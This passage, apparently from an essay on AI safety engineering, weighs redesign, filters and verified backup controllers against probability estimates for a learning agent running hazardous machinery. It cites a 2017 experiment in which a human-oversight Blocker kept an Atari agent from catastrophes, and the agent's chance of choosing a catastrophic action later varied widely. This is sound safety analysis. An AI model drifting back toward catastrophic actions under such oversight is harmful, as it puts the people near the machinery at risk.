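This is the strongest case for estimation, but the company has other options. Rushby ranks the ways to deal with an unacceptable hazard, with redesign first, then safety features or warning devices, then special procedures and training. The company could slow the machinery enough for a filter to act in time, or build a verified backup controller. If it can do neither, and nobody can provide a trustworthy estimate, it shouldn't give M the job.

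If M kept learning, it would also need a new estimate after every update. Saunders and colleagues found that, after the agent in the 2017 experiment had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. They attribute this to the agent gradually forgetting how bad catastrophes were, because the Blocker kept it away from them, and having to try them again. A developer who measured the probability when it was low would have concluded that the agent was safe. A certified gate and backup that meet Wan and colleagues' conditions would not need a new safety argument after each update.
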